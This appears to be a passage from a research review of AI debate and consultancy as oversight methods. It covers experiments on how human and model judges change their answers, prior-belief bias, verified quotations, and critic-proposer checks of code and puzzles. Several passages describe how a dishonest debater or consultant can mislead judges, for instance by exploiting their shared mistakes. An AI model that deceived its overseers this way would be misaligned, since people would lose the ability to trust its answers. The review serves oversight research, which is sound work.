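This is harder for real questions, because somebody has to choose the set of questions the 2% refers to and work out how to check whether people's error rate on it is that low. One reader of the proposal pointed out that for many important questions, nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers, which would allow at least a rough estimate. The same reader worried that all the judgments relevant to a narrow question might fall within Bob's 2%, which would let him block even a true conclusion. The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and UK AISI is unsure how much of it would hold without that assumption.

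A simpler precaution is to have a fresh judge assess each sub-claim in isolation. If the judge sees only "8 + 6 = 16" and doesn't know which total it supports, a preference for 43 can't influence the answer. This helps keep the premise independent of the conclusion and prevents double-counting. Isolating sub-claims can be difficult, though, since judges in the OpenAI debates sometimes had to read the earlier rounds to understand the final claims.

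But isolation doesn't help if the judge would make the same mistake without knowing the conclusion. Someone who believes that 8 + 6 = 16 will say so in any context. Adding judges, as in experiments with juries, helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and a debater who can find those questions will mislead all three. The honest debater would do better to ask for a check that doesn't depend on the shared mistake, such as counting out eight coins and then six more.

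## Experiments that record the judge's belief before the debate

If a judge thinks that 8 + 6 is 16, counting out coins will correct the mistake, as long as the judge gives up that belief when the count comes to 14. Researchers can test whether real judges give up their mistakes by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

A useful debate makes judges abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones. If debaters could persuade judges of either answer equally well, judges would abandon both kinds of answer equally readily. Hardly any judges would switch answers if debates only confirmed what they already believed.

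### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments so that about half the judges would start out wrong. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exascale supercomputers and mirror molecules. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements. One general pair was about whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. A specific pair under it was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

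The researchers recruited participants online. Participants chose between the two general statements and then between two specific ones, and rated their confidence. In the main debate experiment, participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy instead. Five experiments produced 507 usable judgments, each from a different person.

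Accuracy in the main debate experiment rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The consultancy judges' average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while the debate judges' rose from 58 to 68.

The starting accuracy of 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so part of the 16-point gain may be regression to the mean. Two of the other experiments help to check this because their participants also answered before and after reading a debate, and only then discussed it, either with other people or with two AI models.

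| Experiment | People | Abandoned a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, judging alone | 92 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Debate, before a discussion with people | 127 | 7 of 66 (11%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
| Debate, before a discussion with models | 105 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Together, the three debate groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of that increase than sixteen, and with 324 people the gain is very unlikely to be chance. Readers of a debate were about twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. People who talked to a consultant changed their minds more often, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so changing their minds was not evidence that they had learned the truth.

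Debate helped people who held the false general belief most. In the main experiment, their accuracy on the specific questions rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of people who held the true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Even after a debate, people with the false belief scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, in every version of the experiment.

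### The general belief behind each argument

Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the general statement on its side and never to assume the opposite one. They thought that otherwise, models trained to be truthful might end up arguing for the same position in different words. The debater with the false statement about American policy therefore had to reason as if nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and it told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

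A judge who already believes that supersonic airliners never existed will find this argument convincing. But that belief was the judge's reason for doubting the ban before the debate, so the argument gives them no independent premise. If they become more confident, they have counted the belief twice. A judge who has heard of Concorde will reject the argument at its first step, so they gain no independent premise either.

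The other debater could point out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A judge might have grounds for believing this that don't depend on any view about American policy, such as having seen the aircraft in a museum. An airliner in service makes it hard to believe that supersonic flight was unworkable, so the judge can reject the false statement and choose the ban by elimination. This gives the judge good grounds for preferring the ban to the other statement, but much weaker grounds for believing it, because Concorde's existence doesn't show that the United States banned anything. If there had been a third option, such as fuel prices ending American interest, Concorde would not have helped the judge choose between that and the ban.

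The same structure affects the transfer test, in which 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over, because the final accuracy is almost the same as when people answered the question under debate. The evidence is thin, because the 58.4% could easily be chance and the margin of error on the comparison with people who answered the debated question runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

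If a larger experiment did find transfer, the judges might have learned only that supersonic airliners existed, which counts against the false statement in all ten questions on that topic. That would be worth learning, but the hundred questions would then be closer to ten independent ones. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

### Models with an assigned belief

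It is harder to get a model judge to start with a wrong belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85.3% of the time before any debate, presumably because the facts were in its training data. Carro and colleagues therefore assigned it a belief by stating one of the two general beliefs in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

When Claude started with the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% before the debates to 93.4% after them. When it started with the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The average over both only fell from 52.3% to 50.8%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have missed that accuracy rose in one group and fell in the other.

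When the researchers gave Claude the false belief, it still chose the right statement in 26 of 198 cases before the debate. After reading the debate, it abandoned 23 of those 26 right answers and corrected only 13 of its 172 wrong ones. Almost all of its final verdicts matched the false belief.

Either shift alone could be chance, but Claude moved in the same directions in the transfer test, from 88.9% to 96.5% with the true belief and from 14.6% to 5.6% with the false one. It did so again in seven further sets of debates that the researchers ran with panels of judges. Consultancy had the opposite effect. Claude fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one, as expected of a judge that defers to whoever is talking to it.

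Other models reacted differently to the same debates.

| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief | With no assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 92.9% → 96.0% |
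| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 91.8% → 91.3% |

Debate widened the gap between GPT-5.2's accuracy with a true assigned belief and with a false one, even more than it did for Claude. But with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 was the only model in the table whose accuracy improved significantly after debate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief they were assigned, though with the false belief they were still wrong at least 73% of the time.

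The instructions may explain some of this. The model had to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions" but could also revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model could find these instructions contradictory, so its verdicts may reflect how it follows instructions and not whether it changed its mind. The wording also changed between the two measurements. Before the debate, the model had to say which statement it thought correct. Afterwards, it had to take its earlier answer into account and ignore its general knowledge. A model that used its general knowledge to get 26 answers right could have lost many of them just by following that last instruction.

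When Claude is assigned a belief and sticks to it, it may be playing a role rather than failing to follow the evidence. Its results with an assigned belief are therefore weak evidence about how it treats its own beliefs. They are better evidence about how a judge behaves when developers tell it what to think and then ask it to be fair. Claude's decline with no assigned belief doesn't have this problem, but it narrowly misses statistical significance.

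Three small open models had a simpler weakness, sensitivity to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. The arguments themselves did not change, so many of these verdicts depended on order, which has no bearing on the answer.

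### Juries

Combining the verdicts of judges who start with different beliefs might cancel some of their mistakes. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The groups reuse answers from the experiments above, so these results don't independently confirm the benefit of debate. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, so simple voting after the debate did about as well as expected.

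But in groups where most people shared the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

Letting people discuss the debate for a few minutes raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Before the discussion, more confident people were more often right. Among those who had read a debate, people at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Claude judges with a false belief, however, were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

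The researchers also formed panels of three Claude judges in which two had one belief and the third had the other. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could account for most of the fall. When agreement was optional, accuracy stayed at about 50%. Judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answers than judges in the majority, and those who changed had more often been right than wrong. After the debate, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief abandoned a right answer, compared with 17.7% of those with the false belief who abandoned a wrong one.

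Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The judges also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Few people have strong opinions on the ten topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, on which many people do. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a series of factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In the debate sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it, both citing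 sources, and the judge could question either. Other sessions used consultancy.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. They report an advantage for debate of 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics is not statistically significant. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The advantage is larger among mainstream judges because consultancy misled them.

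Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, the judge switched to the consultant's answer 74.7% of the time if the consultant was right and 50.7% of the time if it was wrong. A switch therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of the consultant's answer, and about 1.3 among mainstream judges.

Confident judges were harder to correct. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers from judges whose initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, and 33.3% of those from judges who started above 70. This difference may be rational, because a judge who is 60% sure of a wrong answer should change it on evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5, while a judge who is 90% sure needs a ratio above 9. The experiment can't show whether these judges were stubborn, because it didn't measure how strong the evidence in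 the debates was or whether the judges had good reasons for their confidence.

The judges' final confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy judges did worse than if they had always said 50%.

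Before the debates, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so distrust of the official view of the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether a person would be wrong about masks or aerosols. In the experiments on unfamiliar topics, by contrast, a judge's general belief had usually predicted their specific answer. The COVID-19 results are therefore good evidence that debate can help people with different outlooks, but weaker evidence on whether it can change an answer that follows from the outlook itself.

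The same may be true of the model judges in this study. GPT-4o reached the right answer after 78.5% of debates when its instructions included a participant's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, which the debaters also knew, and after 69.8% when it had no persona. A model assigned a belief about vaccines can still weigh the evidence on cloth masks, but a model that has to believe supersonic aircraft don't exist is much less free to weigh the evidence about them. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change only with model judges, so their human results cover only COVID-19.

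### When the judge has already seen the AI's answer

People who check an AI's answer often know what it answered and believe that it is usually right, so their prior belief comes from the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct, and chose questions so that it was right on three out of four.

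In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability, questioned a chatbot freely, and gave a new probability. Half of them first read arguments that a model had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. Accuracy rose after the conversations, but only to 71%, which is lower than if people had accepted the model's own answer every time.

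Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, though Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges in 2024.

A rough calculation suggests why reading both arguments might help. If a model is right 75% of the time whichever answer is correct, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3. People who had read both arguments raised their odds on the model's answer by an average factor of about 2.9, close to what its accuracy would justify. People who had not read them raised their odds by a factor of about 5. The close match may be partly luck, because the participants didn't know the 75% figure and their conversations could have given them other evidence. But the people who saw only one side seem to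 have treated the model's answer as stronger evidence than it was.

The people who read both arguments were more cautious, and their probabilities were slightly less accurate overall because the model was usually right and people who confidently deferred to it were usually right too. Showing both sides is most useful when errors are rare but have serious consequences.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they might look into. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer also scored 73%.

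After researching GPT-4's answer, people were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even with a $15 reward for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Even when an answer's conclusion is false, most of its many small claims are true, and confirming each one may make the whole answer look better.

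Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was wrong on questions where the information online is also misleading, so people who had never seen its answer would have drifted the same way. Checking how the ten unaided people answered just those questions would help settle this, though the group is small and its scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 58% and 50%.

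If Recchia and colleagues are right, letting the judge check a premise is not enough, because a judge who knows which answer the premise supports may search for confirmation, stop after finding some, and believe the check was independent.

### Agreement and the apparent quality of an argument

A prior belief can also influence a judge earlier, by changing how good an argument seems. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to rate the persuasiveness of short texts from 1 to 7. In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence contains an argument, and human raters gave both a 1. Models often rated a sentence they agreed with above a carefully written argument for the opposite view, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

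In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues examined, the model's written reasoning included a remark that the text didn't support the claim. The model still gave a high score in these cases, often because the claim was generally accepted.

The models' ratings might be defensible if true claims are more persuasive. To test this defense, the researchers invented a man called Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts, and trained a model on about a thousand documents that praised him. Its rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. These changes are among the largest, and the average shifts were between one and two points. Since there were no facts about Anvik, the shifts can only have come from what the model had learned to believe.

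Zahraei and colleagues had models score debates in which both speakers used the same speech structure. The speaker on the true side got higher scores. On claims about harmful stereotypes, the gap ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points across models. Asking the models to explain their reasoning often widened the gap.

A judge who has to decide which answer is true, rather than which debater argued better, should use what they already know. A judge who knows that bleach is poisonous is right to rule against a debater who recommends drinking it. But the judge would be counting that knowledge twice if they also decided that the other debater argued well because the conclusion is true, and then treated the quality of the argument as further evidence for the conclusion.

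People seem to have the same difficulty. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) reported in *Cognition* that people judge everyday arguments more by what they already believe than by how good the arguments are. The human raters who gave both bleach sentences a 1 don't contradict this, because seeing that a single sentence contains no argument is much easier than being fair to a reasonable argument for a view one rejects.

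In other experiments, researchers have had to guess the judge's belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* describes debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, saw each question debated many times by different pairs of models, and it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time. The researchers suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. That is plausible, but the judge would have been just as consistent if it had no opinion and one side of each question were easier to defend. Asking the judge for its answers before the debates would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

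Debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed, which the researchers determined by asking each debater every question repeatedly and in different words. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model without knowing its beliefs, it usually rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Sincere arguments might win debates because they hold together better over several rounds, or the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, since language models learn from similar data. When the researchers described the judge as someone who would disagree with the debater, the debater often chose to defend the judge's side instead of its own.

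### What a change of mind can show

Judges may score well simply because they already believed the right answers. Recording their beliefs before the debate rules out this simplest explanation when a judge goes from wrong to right, since the verdict then doesn't merely restate what the judge believed about that question. When judges change wrong answers much more often than right ones, and judges in consultancy don't, something in the debates is favouring the truth. A second chance to think can't explain the difference, because the consultancy judges had one too.

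Comparing a judge's answers before and after a debate doesn't show whether the judge gained better reasons for the same answer. In the main experiment on unfamiliar topics, 34 of the 38 people who started with the right answer kept it. Some of them may have started with a guess and ended with good reasons, which a debate is supposed to provide, but they are counted as unchanged.

It also doesn't show why the 19 people who corrected a wrong answer did so. One might have remembered seeing Concorde and realised that this ruled out the false statement. Another might have felt that one debater sounded more confident. Both count as successes, and both might report the same confidence, but the argument gave only the first person grounds for the verdict.

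The second person's method may even work fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the answers, so the debater with the true statement was usually arguing for what it believed, and if models argue better for their own beliefs, sounding surer was a sign of being right. But a judge who uses this method is relying indirectly on what the model believes. On a question the model gets wrong, the debater with the false statement would be arguing sincerely, and the same judge would side with it. Experimenters could test for this by holding debates on questions where they know the debaters' belief is false and seeing which way the judges move.

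## Experiments that vary what the judge can check

A judge who sides with whichever debater sounds surer is taking that debater's word for the answer. The judge may not have to rely on the debater's word if the debater offers something to check, such as a quotation or a test case. Researchers have run some debates in which judges could check a great deal and others in which they could check very little. Comparing them helps show whether debate works by giving judges evidence or only by giving them claims to believe.

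### Quotations from a hidden text

The earliest results came from two 2022 studies in which Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions. Debaters had one turn each in the first study and two in the second, and neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues cite these studies as a sign that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

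Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge. Their debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. In each turn they could show the judge up to 250 characters from the story, which the software marked as verbatim. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

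Khan and colleagues did find a gain with AI debaters, using a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the same kind of story. People who judged its debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%.

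### What a verified quotation establishes

The software in Khan and colleagues' experiments searches the story for a debater's quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified if it finds the same words. This gives the judge the premise that these words appear in the story. The search result supports that premise regardless of whether the debater is honest or which answer the judge prefers.

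The premise is narrow, though. The words "he was guilty" would pass the check even if the full sentence were "Nobody believed he was guilty." The judge also can't verify claims about what the story leaves out. One example argument from Khan and colleagues is about whether a narrator regards a man called Gorb as a hero. The debater quotes the narrator saying "I wasn't buying it" and adds that he never expresses admiration for Gorb. The judge can confirm the quotation but would have to read the whole story to confirm the second claim. If the opponent, who also has the story, doesn't quote an admiring passage, the judge has some reason to accept the claim.

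Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average against 3.5%. To explain this, Michael and colleagues hypothesize that a claim becomes more reliable when an opponent fails to refute it, so debaters can rely less on quotations. A consultancy has no opponent to supply the passages that a dishonest consultant leaves out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant.

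Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Human judges seem to have worked similarly, since 81% of survey respondents said they relied mostly on quotations.

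This is good evidence that most of the benefit came from the quotations. The arguments may still have helped human judges, who would find a bare list of quotations hard to follow. Verification helps only if the judge pays attention to it, and model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to.

### When the judge sees the same information

A judge who has never seen the story can easily learn something from a few quotations. If the judge then does better than guessing, this may show only that the debaters passed on information the judge could have used without them.

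Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. When an article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with a debate than with the question alone. But every judge did best when it read the article itself.

Debate helped less when the judge saw everything the debaters saw, on text-only questions that included mathematics, logic and science. GPT-3.5 judged significantly better after a debate than alone, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's improvement could have been chance. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that when GPT-4 was both judge and debater, it judged less accurately with debate than without it on nine of ten question sets. They point out that a judge with the same information as the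 debaters can use its own knowledge and disregard the debate.

People did improve in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, even though the researchers hid no text from them. But these people knew much less about the topics than the debaters did.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges also had too little training for the task, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. When they asked judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same. They suggest that weaker judges may have preferred their own reasoning to better reasoning from the debaters. If so, a judge that tries to work out the answer independently can reach worse verdicts than one that follows the debate.

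Debate had a clearer benefit when the stronger model chose its own side and chose wrongly. Judges noticed the mistake much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, though they also rejected correct answers somewhat more often. That may be a good tradeoff for a developer who wants to avoid rewarding mistakes.

### Critics of code and logic puzzles

The proposer-critic experiments by Elasky and colleagues are the most informative about checking, because the judge could see the whole problem and the whole answer. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden test cases, and a puzzle answer counts as correct if it matches a stored solution.

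The proposer and a critic each spoke twice, and then a weaker judge ruled on the proposer's answer. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct answers and wrong ones. The F1 score for correct answers is

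F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepted, FP the number of wrong answers it accepted, and FN the number of correct answers it rejected. The F1 score for wrong answers uses the same formula, with TP as the number of wrong answers rejected and the two kinds of mistake swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. Another judge that accepts 63 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 78% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.71.

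| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all answers | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
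| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The arrows point from consultancy to debate. Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two, although a gain of three to five points in those two could have gone undetected.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, and it barely increased how often they rejected correct ones. If the verdicts serve as rewards, accepting a wrong answer trains a model to repeat the mistake.

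Hearing only the proposer made judges more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. When Opus 4.5 saw a puzzle answer with no speeches, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of the answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. After hearing the proposer's defence, it wrongly rejected only 2.5% but wrongly accepted 27.7%. Adding a critic reduced wrong acceptances to 18.5% without bringing back the wrong rejections.

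A problem about trees, which are networks that branch out from a single root, shows how a critic could help. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, or report that no such tree exists. With three nodes, the minimum total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program would accept a total of 3 or 4. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge then worked it out for itself, traced an input that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

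This judge had good grounds for its verdict. The critic told it where to look, but the judge didn't need to trust the critic's account of what was there.

### The critic's advantage and the judge's checking

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

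The first condition is about the difference between two models, the critic and the judge. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone doesn't predict where debate will help. The pairings differed in the critic's lead over the judge, and in the two where debate failed, the critic had practically no lead.

To assess the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' written reasoning and record whether they had done any checking of their own. The last column of the table gives the results for correct verdicts. The judges in the first three pairings nearly always checked, with or without a critic. The judges in the other two checked less often once a critic had spoken, and gpt-oss-20B's rate fell from 82% to 31%. No person confirmed these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling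 errors alone are unlikely to explain a fall of 51 points.

In one of gpt-oss-20B's mistakes, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge then wrote a table in which the program handled zero as a special case and printed 1. The code contained no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. If the judge had believed the critic, it would have reached the correct verdict from a false premise. The judge needed to trace the program correctly to have good grounds for rejecting it.

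The five pairings can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because three met both and two met neither. If a critic is better than the judge, a judge who copies the critic's verdict without checking it will also become more accurate. In the three pairings where the judge improved, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, which copying would also produce. Judges may therefore need only the first condition to become more accurate. The second matters for whether a judge has its own grounds for its conclusion, and the evidence for it comes from the transcripts rather than the scores. Showing judges the critic's verdict without its reasons would help separate the effects of the two conditions.

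Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits the five pairings they tested, and are cautious about generalising further. Both puzzle pairings gained but two of the three code pairings did not, so differences between the tasks or the models may also matter.

Debate adds less when the judge can find flaws without a critic. The original instructions told judges to be sceptical of the proposer and to construct their own checks. With simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which is why Elasky and colleagues give the overall range as 7 to 16 points. When they also replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, the gain fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. The judge's macro-F1 after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in all three setups, while its macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82.

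Speeches after the critic's opening added nothing measurable. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw only that opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds were no better than one. In the proofs about ideal debaters, it takes many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but a judge can check a counterexample to a program as soon as the critic states it. Rebuttals could still help train debaters, but this experiment didn't test that.

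The judges' checks were also not fully independent of the proposer. When judges wrongly accepted a puzzle answer, they had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it. In one consultancy, the proposer described its grid as four copies of the input, some of them flipped. The judge confirmed row by row that the grid matched this description and accepted the answer, although 165 cells were wrong. One of the worked examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on it. Checking the answer against the rule could justify accepting the answer only if the judge already had reason to accept the rule.

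Judges and critics also couldn't run programs, so they had to trace them by reasoning, and both sometimes invented errors. In one case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a fault that the line above ruled out. Critics disputed a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates, but a correct answer in under 2% of puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think that a false trace of a program is easier to make plausible than a false claim about a puzzle. A judge who could run the program would have much better grounds for accepting or rejecting a critic's objection.

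### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Debate has beaten ordinary consultancy in most of these experiments, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the usual result shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

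One remedy is to let the judge hear both sides without letting them answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy and compares it with debate to measure how much refutation contributes. Elasky and colleagues tried a related comparison on code, in which two consultants independently wrote and defended their own answers, and found that more advocacy did not substitute for criticism. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference in the first Qwen pairing and lowered the judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points in the second.

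Open consultancy doesn't force anyone to defend a wrong answer, but a judge can do well in it just by believing whatever the AI says. Sudhir and colleagues point out that trusting the AI this way is not supervision, and it would not discourage a less honest AI from lying.

Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Let p(true) be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

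ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge gives 80% to a truthful AI's answer, p(true), and 60% to a lying AI's answer, p(false), the score is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes every AI equally scores 0, however often the AI is right. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, p(false) is 1 − p(true), because the judge reads the same transcript either way. A judge who gives the true answer 80% therefore scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

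The measure was tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. The results use a version of the score equal to 2 × [p(true) − p(false)], so the maximum is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge alone scored 1.24, the judge after a single argument from one side scored 1.23, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

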